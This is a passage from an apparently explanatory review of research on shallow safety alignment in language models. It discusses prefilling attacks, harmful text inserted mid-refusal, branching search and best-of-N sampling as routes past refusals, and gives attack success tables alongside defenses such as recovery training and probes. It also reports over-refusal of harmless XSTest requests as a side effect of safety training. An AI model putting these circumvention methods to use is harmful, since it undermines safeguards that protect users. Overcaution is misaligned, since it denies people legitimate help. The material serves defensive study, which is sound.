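where $V^*$ measures how good an outcome the model can expect from the longer prefix. The formula has no factor for how often the model reaches the prefix. An appendix to Young's paper contains a similar result for positions inside the harm horizon, where the solution lowers each token's probability according to the harm expected after it.

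If the base model has the example's original probabilities and $\lambda$ is 5, the optimum lowers the probability of complying from 0.1 to 0.033 and raises the probability of turning back from 0.3 to 0.985. The share of harmful answers drops from 7% to 0.05%, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.070. Changing only the first token's probabilities could achieve the same share, but the probability of complying would have to fall to 0.0007, and the KL divergence would be 0.101. The shallow solution diverges more because it also suppresses the harmless answers that begin to comply and then turn back.

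In this example, the standard objective favors deep alignment, so a model that stays shallow has not reached the optimum. Young's claim holds when later tokens cannot affect harm. When they can, alignment may stay shallow because training stops long before it changes the model's behavior in states it seldom visits.

Young also shows that, for small $\lambda$, the divergence from the base model at each position is at most of the order of $\lambda^2 I_t$, and offers this as an explanation for the measured decline in per-token KL divergence. But this bound is for an average over the aligned model's own answers, whereas the best-known measurements used harmful answers from another model. The divergence can differ widely between the two. At the optimum in the example, the second token's divergence is 1.11 after a harmful start but only 0.036 on average over the model's own answers. The low divergence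 measured late in harmful answers is therefore better evidence of unfinished training than of a shallow optimum.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the opening of an answer also shifts later probabilities. Young argues that beyond the horizon these shifts are unrelated to harm. If so, an aligned model could differ from its base model late in a harmful answer without being any more likely to abandon it, a prediction of the theory that researchers could test.

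### Confident predictions leave little to learn

Lyu and colleagues start from autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun. Formally, for any small $\varepsilon$, each training text has a position after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$.

A model computes a raw number, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If a token has probability $p$, a small increase in its logit raises $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times that increase. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so the same small change in the logit has much less effect on a confident prediction.

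The supervised loss for a token is $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gives that token. Training raises the token's logit, and the gradient on that logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. After "I cannot", the base model already gives high probability to much of the rest of a refusal, so most of the gradient comes from the opening words.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient at late positions is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ at the start of training, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They extend the result to many training steps, provided the learning rate is small enough. The largest permitted rate shrinks as the number of steps grows. This also limits how far training can move the parameters in total, which accounts for part of the stability at late positions.

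DPO trains on harmful answers and makes them less probable, but it can still leave their later tokens close to the base model. The probabilities of these tokens are hard to change if the model continues the harmful answer confidently. DPO's gradient also contains a factor, $\sigma(-\beta k)$, that multiplies every token's contribution. Here $k$ is the gap $m(y_w)-m(y_l)$ from the DPO loss, with the refusal as the preferred answer, the harmful answer as the rejected one and the base model as the reference. The factor starts at 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.047 once $k$ reaches 30, and changes to the opening tokens alone could produce a gap of that size. In that case, the later tokens lose most of their influence on training before the model has learned much from them.

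The proof's weak point is its assumption that the model is nearly certain of the next token. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probability on answers to 256 harmful requests and found that it rose, then leveled off at an average of around 0.5. The theorem bounds the squared size of the softmax's slopes by $2\varepsilon$, which equals 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. That squared size is below 1 for every softmax at any level of confidence, so the theorem places no real limit on late gradients at the measured probabilities.

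The gradient from each later token would also be about half the maximum, and because a refusal has many more later tokens than opening ones, the later tokens could contribute more in total. An average of 0.5 may combine many near-certain tokens with a few very uncertain ones, which would then supply most of the gradient from later tokens.

Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings fit equally well. This suggests a looser version of their argument, that much of the late gradient may only train the model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another, which would not improve safety. That is plausible, but the theorem is about the size of the late gradient, not what it contains.

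### Harmful text after a long refusal

If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, a harmful passage could be dangerous anywhere in an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested whether a short harmful passage could redirect an answer that had so far been a refusal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and its success rate generally rose with passage length. Ten harmful tokens were often enough to redirect the answer, even after a long refusal.

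These rates probably overstate the harm, because an attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase from a fixed list, even if the continuation was confused or useless. Still, given this result, a longer refusal at the start is unlikely to protect these models.

In the experiment, the model tended to continue the most recent text. Autoregressive consistency does not fully explain this, because the prefix contains both a refusal and a harmful passage, and continuing either would be consistent with part of it.

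### Incomplete learning

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that later tokens stay close to the base model because the gradient signal decays at later positions. Early tokens receive stronger gradients, they argue, because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. An earlier version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), describes shallow alignment as an inevitable result of autoregressive training.

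They define the size of the gradient at each position but do not report measurements of it. The argument also seems too general, because pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss and base models still learn to predict late tokens well. In a transformer, each position also has direct access to all earlier ones, so the gradient's path doesn't have to get longer as the answer does.

Bach and colleagues tried to locate unfinished training by counting base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. After harmful prefixes, the count fell from about 45 at the earliest positions to 35 at later ones. But probabilities add up to 1, so training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others, which creates base-favored tokens. The count was highest where training had changed the model most, so it is a doubtful sign of unfinished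 training. The most common base-favored tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting.

Their intervention is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, they penalized tokens that the base model favored, which amplifies whatever changes alignment had made. The success rate of attacks that began the response with four harmful tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If alignment had made no safety-related change after those four tokens, amplifying its changes should not have helped. This counts against Young's prediction, at least for positions soon after a short harmful start.

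However, the penalty was strong enough to keep the divergence from the base model between 6 and 10, whereas the unmodified aligned model's divergence never exceeded about 2. Some of the safety may therefore have come from disrupted answers. Most general benchmark scores changed by less than two percentage points, which makes broad damage less likely but doesn't rule out damage to answers that begin harmfully.

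Bach and colleagues then applied the same idea in training. The success rate of longer harmful prefixes fell from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The training data included harmful answers, so the improvement could come from practice on harmful text rather than from repairing a decayed gradient.

### When training includes harmful starts

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of such practice more directly. They trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data with the same supervised loss on refusals, and varied only the text before each refusal. The table gives attack success rates for 50 tokens of harmful text, the same length used in training.

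| Text before the refusal in training | Harmful text at the start of the answer | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Part of a refusal, then a harmful passage | 11.0% | 3.4% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, as both explanations would predict. Adding harmful starts to the training data made the model much safer without a new kind of loss. This protection transferred only partly to harmful text inside a refusal, and it weakened as the harmful text got longer. Attacks that started the response with 100 harmful tokens succeeded about 21% of the time against both models trained on harmful text. For the third version, the researchers also inserted harmful text where the model was most likely to continue it, so the data alone may not explain the result.

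Young's proposed remedy, a penalty for failing to recover, also uses harmful prefixes that come from outside the model, so the disagreement over whether the objective must change is partly about what "objective" means. These experiments changed the objective if it includes the choice of prefixes to average over, but not if it means only the loss.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The reward depended only on the final answer. To test the models, they had them continue from harmful reasoning written by a weaker model, and GPT-4o judged whether their final answers to 313 harmful requests were safe.

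| Training | Safe answers, 8-billion-parameter model | Safe answers, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.1% | 49.2% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Reinforcement learning that includes harmful starts | 98.7% | 98.1% |

Standard reinforcement learning never started from imposed harmful reasoning, yet it closed more than half of the gap. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, but it fits the two-token example. The smaller model originally gave safe answers to only 58% of these requests when it generated its own reasoning, so during training it would often have reached harmful states without being placed in them, and learned from them.

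Starting answers from harmful text restores the training signal, even if the model rarely produces such text on its own. In the example, if all 16 sampled answers start just after the model complies, 99.7% of groups contain both harmful and harmless answers, regardless of how likely the model is to comply.

Peng and colleagues also tried starting the model on safe reasoning, which worked less well than standard training. The covariance formula suggests this is because the choice of later tokens hardly affects expected harm after a start that nearly guarantees a safe answer. Giving every harmful request a harmful start was also worse than giving one to only some of them, apparently because the model never practiced beginning safely.

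The model learned to correct itself later in its own continuation, not only at the point where the imposed text ended. In 68.9% of the cases where it questioned its reasoning, it first did so after the first quarter of that continuation.

### When harm depends on later text

Some answers become harmful only late, such as one that gives general information about a medicine and then a dangerous dose. In the two-token example, suppose the model always complies at first, so only the second token determines the outcome. Harm information is then 0 at the first token and 0.21 at the second, so the whole training signal falls on the second token.

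In *ShallowDefend*, divergence peaks near the token that records the model's decision, which is some evidence that divergence follows harm information. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. Divergence still fades after the decision, so postponing it mainly moved the region of greatest change, though training also made the text after the decision more robust.

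The harm horizon also depends on what scores the answers. Young notes that a reward model may have its own horizon, which need not match the point where real harm is decided. *Shallow Preference Signals* makes this concern plausible. On one preference dataset, Qi and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the first half of each answer picked the better answer in 72.2% of test cases, compared with 66.0% for one trained on full answers. A reward model that relies mostly on early text would provide little signal for changing later tokens, even when the harm comes late. Because that early text can be as long as half an answer, this could explain a gradual decline in the effect of training better than a sharp drop after five tokens.

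## Recovering after a harmful start

A model with deep safety alignment in the strictest sense would return to a safe answer after any prefix, however much harmful text it contained. Qi and colleagues require the rest of a harmful answer to have a low probability. Taken literally, this standard is too easy to meet, because any particular long text is improbable and a model could avoid one harmful ending by writing another. Young's conditional expected harm captures the idea better because it covers every possible continuation. In a deeply aligned model, it stays low after every harmful prefix.

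A model can have some of the properties that recovery requires without having the others. Its internal state may distinguish harmful text from harmless text, a refusal may be its most likely next step, or harmful continuations may be improbable. Suppose that after a harmful start, a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.3 in total to tokens that continue the harmful answer. A program that always takes the most probable token will begin a refusal every time, but one that samples will continue the harmful answer 30% of the time. A classifier that reads the model's internal state could stop the answer with either program, even if the model gave refusal a probability near zero.

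### A harm signal in the middle of an answer

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that a model's internal state may retain information about safety even while the model generates a harmful response. The clearest evidence comes from *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025). Chat models process a conversation as one long text, with a few special tokens marking the start of each assistant turn. Zhang's team inserted these tokens in the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state at that point.

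They recorded the state at every 25th token of the first 500 in each answer, across 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. On other conversations, the probe was more than 99.5% accurate across several families of models. Probes that read the state at the answer's latest ordinary token did consistently worse. At the very start of an answer, the two kinds of conversation were hard to separate even at the inserted tokens, but this became easier as the answer went on.

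Zhang and colleagues built two safeguards on this result. In the first, which they call rethinking, a program pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, copies the unfinished answer, adds the opening tokens to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more. If a refusal appears, the program returns it and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. The second safeguard also inserts the opening tokens, but it runs the probe at those tokens instead of generating extra text, and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

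To test them, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of those answers as imposed prefixes. The table shows the range of results across four sets of requests for Gemma-2-9b-it after a harmful prefix of 500 tokens.

| Method | Answers refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3% |
| Model trained on recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% |
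| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% |
| Separate safety classifier (IBM's Granite Guardian) | 95.6–99.6% |
| Probe at the inserted tokens | 99.7–100% |

The probe's rate stayed near 100% on every open model tested, with prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of answers on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. That figure excludes refusals by Gemma itself, which refused 14.0% of the same requests.

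A probe may read a signal that the model does not use. The signal is also clearest after someone has inserted the opening tokens, so it may be different or weaker when the model is writing without inserted text. Rethinking is better evidence that the model itself can act on the signal, because it involves no new training. It raised the refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, from below 25% after 100 harmful tokens to more than 95% even after 500.

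But rethinking works by giving the model a new opening, which is where shallow safety training acts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the opening tokens carry the signal because models learn to refuse immediately after them. Their results fit shallow alignment well, since the model can still refuse but rarely starts to do so in the middle of an answer. Rethinking also works better on models with stronger safety training. It worked less well on a small DeepSeek model, although the probe still detected nearly all harmful cases, so a model's internal state can clearly signal harm even when the model seldom refuses.

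Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, while a separate classifier of eight billion parameters needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check an answer of 10,000 tokens. The probe requires access to the model's internal state, and some harmful text may reach the user before a check stops it. Anyone running an open model can switch the checks off. Neither safeguard changes the model's next-token probabilities, so without the checks a harmful continuation is as likely as before.

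### Training on recovery examples

Qi and colleagues changed the model's probabilities by training it on recovery examples. Each example contains a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The abrupt switch makes the text incoherent, so people asked to write good answers would be unlikely to produce it.

The training minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

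The first term rewards the model for producing the refusal after the harmful start. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model does not learn to write them. The second term discourages changes to ordinary behavior by rewarding the original model's answer $y'$ to a harmless request $x'$. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. Half the time $k$ was 0, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ was a random number from 1 to 100.

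They applied this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat and repeated their earlier attacks. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens at the start | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, same benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second benchmark | 84.3% | 1.0% |
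| Optimized text added to the request, same benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized text added to the request, second benchmark | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The results for varied sampling are the most relevant to search, because in that test the model writes its own prefixes. They suggest that training on prefixes supplied to the model also helps when it generates them itself. However, half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more reliably at the start. On the main benchmark, repeated sampling still produced a harmful answer to about one request in nine, and even a low failure rate per attempt can make a harmful answer likely across many branches.

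The prefilling result also holds on a newer model. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *SafeThinker*. Attack success fell from 81.5% to 0.6% with 10 prefilled harmful tokens, and from 68.5% to 0.6% with 40. The recovery-trained model was one part of their system. It resisted prefilling better on its own than the full system did, where 3.3% to 5.5% of these attacks succeeded.

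All of these prefixes were well within the 100 tokens that training covered. Zhang and colleagues tested a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9b-it on longer prefixes. It refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but only 47% to 61% after 500. They counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so some of the other answers may also have been harmless. The decline still indicates that the model learned to recover over a limited range. Lyu and colleagues argue that training should teach recovery throughout an answer, including after harmful text in the middle, rather than only extend this range.

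Further training can also undo recovery. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 50 steps of harmless instruction training cut the Gemma model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from about 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained Llama model lost less safety than the original under harmless fine-tuning, though it remained vulnerable to training on harmful examples. Harmless training damaged the internal signal used by the probe far less than it damaged the model's refusals. After 1,000 steps, the probe still detected more than 99% of harmful answers at 100 tokens.

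### The recovery penalty as a shift in log-odds

Young proposes adding a recovery penalty to the standard alignment objective. Developers choose a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a collection of harmful prefixes. At each position, the penalty is proportional to the chance that the model's next token is not a recovery token.

Consider a single harmful prefix beyond the harm horizon, where the ordinary harm term contributes nothing. Let $p$ be the total probability that the trained model gives to recovery tokens, $p_0$ the base model's probability, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty at that position. The best value of $p$ follows in three steps:

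1. Training minimizes $\beta(1-p)$ plus the KL divergence from the base model.
2. For any given $p$, the divergence is smallest if the recovery tokens keep their relative probabilities and all other tokens keep theirs. It then equals $p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$.
3. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero, so $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-\beta=0$.

Rearranging gives

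$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\beta$$

The penalty therefore adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of recovery, which multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of recovering at the next token, or odds of 1 to 99. Setting $\beta = 5$ multiplies those odds by about 148, to roughly 1.5 to 1, which raises the chance to 60%. If the chance stayed at 60% for every token, a model that samples freely would have only about a 1% chance of producing five tokens without starting to recover.

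The same shift achieves much less when recovery is initially extremely unlikely. It raises a one-in-a-million chance to only about 0.015%, and reaching 50% would take a shift of 13.8. If long harmful prefixes make recovery this unlikely, deep recovery requires a strong penalty and a large change from the base model. Even in the 1% example, the KL divergence at that position is about 2.1.

Young shrinks the penalty with depth, using $\beta=\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ at position $t$. With $\mu=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shift at position 101 is only 1.83, which raises a 1% base chance to 5.9%. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 keeps the shift constant, but the total divergence then grows with the length of the answer.

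The size of the shift at a prefix also depends on how often training uses that prefix compared with how often the model would write it. This is because the penalty averages over the developers' harmful prefixes, while the KL term averages over the model's own answers. The 60% figure applies when the two frequencies are equal. If training uses a prefix ten times as often as the model would write it, the shift there is ten times as large. The penalty therefore acts most strongly on prefixes that ordinary reinforcement learning would rarely reach.

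These formulas describe the optimum, which training may not reach. Young's penalty has a weak gradient when recovery is rare. If the recovery probability $p$ is 1%, the penalty's slope with respect to the log-odds is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the loss that Qi and colleagues use, on a recovery example with a single correct recovery token. Their loss is the more practical one to start with because its gradient is about a hundred times as strong at that point. Young's analysis is theoretical and does not test the penalty on a trained model.

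A recovery token also does not guarantee a full recovery. A model could write "Sorry" and then continue with the harmful answer, as the base models in the earlier refusal experiment sometimes did. Recovery examples partly avoid this problem because they train the model on the whole refusal.

### Changing the order of the candidates

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that models trained to recover from a harmful start can still have harmful tokens among their likely candidates for the next token. It proposes matching the order of the candidates as well as their probabilities.

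Suppose two models both give a probability of 0.97 to the correct refusal token after a harmful start. One spreads the remaining 0.03 over other ways of refusing, and the other over ways of continuing the harmful answer. Both have a loss of $-\ln 0.97$, or about 0.03, on that token. A varied set of refusals would favor the first model somewhat, but the loss from any single example does not distinguish between them. Young's penalty has a similar limitation because it reduces the probability of every token outside the recovery set by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

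Rank matching compares how the model ranks possible responses with how they rank in the distribution the recovery examples are meant to teach, where refusals should rank above harmful continuations. In practice, the method adds a training term that discourages attention to the tokens of the harmful prefix. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one. The added term plausibly helps because the prediction then depends more on the request, which usually leads an aligned model to refuse.

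The StrongREJECT score measures how far an answer usefully helps with a harmful request. On three open models, the method improved the average score by a factor of up to 4.7. The comparison used an attack aimed at this weakness, so it tests the right property. But the ratio does not show how much harmful content remained, and an average gives little information about the worst answers, which matter most if a search generates many candidates and selects among them.

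### Safety training without harmful starts

A model might learn to recover without practicing on harmful prefixes. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) try to make refusal harder to disable inside the network. In many models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the internal state, a pattern of activity that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. When the researchers removed such a direction from Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 92%.

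The method trains the model in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them. A second loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When each training round removed only the latest direction, removing all ten afterwards raised it to 97%. The full method had therefore given the model several independent ways to refuse.

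Coalson and Hong then tested prefilling with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a reply that agrees to the request. Average attack success across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It was at most 5.5% on three of them, but still between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B. Six attacks that altered the request succeeded on Llama-3-8B only 0.5% of the time on average. Several independent ways to refuse can thus protect the start of an answer very well but fail once the answer has begun to comply.

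*ShallowDefend* also trains without harmful prefixes, using reinforcement learning on attack conversations. Its model records a decision to comply or refuse before it replies. In a depth test published in October 2026, the researchers supplied a decision to refuse and then the beginning of a harmful reply in 104 conversations kept out of training.

In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the safety provided by the decision to refuse. Training helped Llama-3.1-8B considerably. It stayed mostly safe after a short harmful start and gradually became less safe as the start grew longer. Qwen3-8B gained little, and with longer starts its trained and untrained versions performed about the same. The decision to refuse remained in the prefix throughout, so these results agree with Lyu and colleagues' finding that harmful text can redirect an answer even after a refusal.

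*ShallowDefend* is designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, so it is not meant to handle long harmful prefixes. Its results and those of Coalson and Hong suggest that the effects of other kinds of safety training can extend some way into an answer, but that how far they extend varies too much between models to assume without testing.

### What recovery costs in usefulness

Qi and colleagues found that recovery training made the model only slightly less useful. An automated judge preferred Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 51.8% of cases before the training and 49.5% afterward. Coalson and Hong found much larger declines when they tested recovery examples on more models. Each cell below gives the share of 50 harmless XSTest requests that the model answered, followed by its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

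| Model | Original | Recovery examples | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72%, 6.0 | 30%, 5.0 | 46%, 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98%, 6.4 | 26%, 3.8 | 92%, 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98%, 6.8 | 40%, 4.0 | 88%, 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100%, 6.8 | 100%, 6.8 | 76%, 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94%, 7.0 | 98%, 4.8 | 96%, 7.1 |

After recovery training, all five models still answered more than 95% of ordinary requests, which may explain why the drawback looked small to Qi and colleagues. The new refusals were concentrated among harmless requests that sound dangerous. The comparison somewhat favors fail-closed training, because its training data included 200 other XSTest requests, which directly taught the models to answer such requests.

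The recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B lost nothing on these two tests, but its accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 67.5% to 51.4%. It also gained little protection against attacks that alter the request, whose average success rate fell from 47.5% to 39.6%. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in their recovery-trained version of this model, which gave harmful answers 94% of the time under one such attack, compared with 92% for the original. Yet their version usually recovered from prefixes of 100 tokens and refused slightly fewer harmless XSTest requests than the original. A model that recovers from harmful prefixes therefore doesn't necessarily refuse more harmless requests or resist other attacks better.

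The side effects of *ShallowDefend* depend on the model and the reward. One version rewards the model for choosing the correct decision, and the other uses a separate classifier to judge the reply. Across five sets of attack conversations, the first and second versions raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% and 92.9%, respectively, on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 46.1% to 93.4% and 87.6% on Qwen3-8B. But refusals of harmless XSTest requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% and 21.6% on Llama, and from 7.2% to 26.4% and 16.8% on Qwen3. Conversation quality fell on Llama and improved on Qwen3. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but those tests did not use the chat format in which the safety training operates, so they could easily fail to detect a loss of usefulness in conversation.

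Young argues that refusing in the middle of an answer can sometimes be worse than finishing it with suitable context, since the reader keeps whatever the model has already written. These tests do not measure this problem because none of them scores a partial answer by what it leaves out.

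## How much branching changes what a model is likely to produce

Step-level search looks like a way around shallow safety alignment. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety training changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer.
2. Step-level search generates most of its candidates after those tokens.
3. Candidates generated there follow probabilities close to the base model's.
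4. Search therefore reaches harmful text that safety training would have blocked.

The first premise is well supported for Llama 2 and the first Gemma models, but less so for current ones. The second is true by design. If an answer has ten steps and the search generates four candidates for each step, 36 of the 40 candidates start after the opening. The evidence for the third comes mostly from measurements taken along harmful answers that another model wrote.

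Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. An ordinary answer also gets nearly all its tokens from late positions, yet aligned models seldom give harmful answers, because the prefix at those positions is usually a refusal, which even a base model tends to continue. Search changes how many candidates the model generates and which of them survive, but not the next-token probabilities after a given prefix. It needs a prefix that isn't a refusal before it can reach a harmful answer, so the risk depends on how it gets that prefix.

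### Imposed, sampled and search-selected prefixes

Qi and colleagues found attack success rates of more than 50% on Llama-2-7B-Chat when they imposed the opening of the answer as a prefix. Those rates apply only once the opening is in place, and a search that starts from the request has to generate it first.

Imposed text may also put a model in an unusual state. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that when a prefix departs from what the model was going to write, the model spreads its probability over more tokens (its output has higher entropy). The model can also report the prefilling when asked. Its behavior after imposed text is therefore an uncertain guide to its behavior after a harmful start that it wrote itself.

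A sampled prefix avoids refusal only by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often complete answers do so in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any attack, and compared a single answer built from the most probable token at each position with 10,000 sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

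| Model | Single most-probable-token answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would report harm for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Olmo's result suggests a much lower error rate, at most about 2 in 100,000 on that model's answers. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to account for most of the Llama and Qwen models' rates, unless the judge did far worse on their answers.

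A search-selected prefix is text that the model sampled and the scoring function kept, even if the model would rarely produce it in a single attempt. It might affect the model as the model's ordinary writing does or, because it is improbable, more as imposed text does. The experiments with imposed and ordinary sampled text don't settle which.

### A worked example

Suppose a model receives a harmful request, and its first step contains the whole opening of the answer. That step avoids refusal with probability 0.001. If it does, the second step is harmful with probability 0.5. Assume attempts are independent and the scoring function always scores branches that lead to harm above those that don't.

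A single answer is harmful with probability 0.0005. Best-of-64 finds a harmful answer with probability

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{64}\approx 3.2\%$$

Suppose the search generates 64 first steps, then four continuations of each first step that avoids refusal. Each first step has a probability of $0.001\times(1-0.5^4)$, or about 0.00094, of leading to a harmful answer. Across all 64, the chance of finding a harmful answer is 5.8%. Generating more continuations can raise this only to 6.2%, the chance that at least one of the 64 first steps avoids refusal.

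The second column of results below is for a longer harmful task. Five later steps must also go the harmful way, each with probability 0.5. For each step, the search generates four candidates and continues from one harmful candidate.

| Method | One later step | Five later steps |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 64 first steps, then four candidates per step | 5.8% | 4.5% |
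| Ceiling set by the 64 first steps | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Imposed opening, one sample | 50% | 3.1% |
| Imposed opening, then four candidates per step | 93.8% | 72.4% |

Branching raises the rate by less than a factor of two for the short task but by more than a factor of twenty for the long one. As in the Game of 24, this is because the search can retry a failed step without repeating the steps before it. In both columns, the rate stays below 6.2% when the search writes its own opening. With an imposed opening, the rate can exceed 6.2%, and branching then makes a large difference.

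If each candidate has a 0.001 probability of avoiding refusal at each of two steps, a search with 64 candidates per step gets past both only 0.4% of the time. That is still about 60 times the rate for best-of-64, which has to get past both refusals within a single answer. But each further step at which the model refuses this reliably would cut the search's rate by another factor of 16.

### Shallow and deep alignment under the same search

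The search does not always do best against shallow alignment. In the earlier example, the shallow model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and finishes it with probability 0.8, while the deeper one starts with probability 0.08 and finishes with probability 0.01. The last column adds a model that resists at both points.

| Method | Shallow: 0.001, then 0.8 | Deeper: 0.08, then 0.01 | Both: 0.001, then 0.01 |
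|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.001% |
| Best-of-64 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.06% |
| 64 first steps, four continuations each | 6.2% | 18.3% | 0.25% |
| Imposed start, one sample | 80% | 1% | 1% |

Branching adds little against the shallow model because nearly every harmful start already leads to a harmful finish. Against the deeper model, many first steps survive, and each gives the search four more chances at the step where the model resists. The deeper model, which has the weaker opening, is therefore about three times as exposed to this search as the shallow model, even though it is 80 times safer after an imposed start.

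This comparison holds the harm rate of a single answer fixed, but real training may change it. Recovery training that deepens alignment without weakening the opening would move a model from the first column to the last and reduce the search's success rate from 6.2% to 0.25%.

### What the example leaves out

The probability of a harmful answer varies too much between requests for one number to represent them all. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to 82% of the requests, even with 10,000 samples for each. If every request had the same 0.3% chance of a harmful answer, each would almost certainly have produced at least one. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

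*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each request as having its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). The share of requests for which all $N$ attempts fail falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is one of the distribution's parameters. If every request had the same success probability, this share would fall exponentially with $N$.

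Suppose that 1% of requests avoid refusal one time in ten and the rest never do. The average probability is still 0.001, but 64 first steps get past refusal on 1.0% of requests rather than 6.2%. They almost always succeed on the vulnerable requests, so a low average can hide requests on which the opening gives hardly any protection against search.

A response can also avoid refusing without starting a harmful answer. A model trained with safe-completions may begin by offering safe partial help, and the chance that a harmful answer follows could be far below 0.5. Even in a model with shallow alignment, an opening that barely avoids refusal may be full of warnings and lead to a different answer than a plain agreement would.

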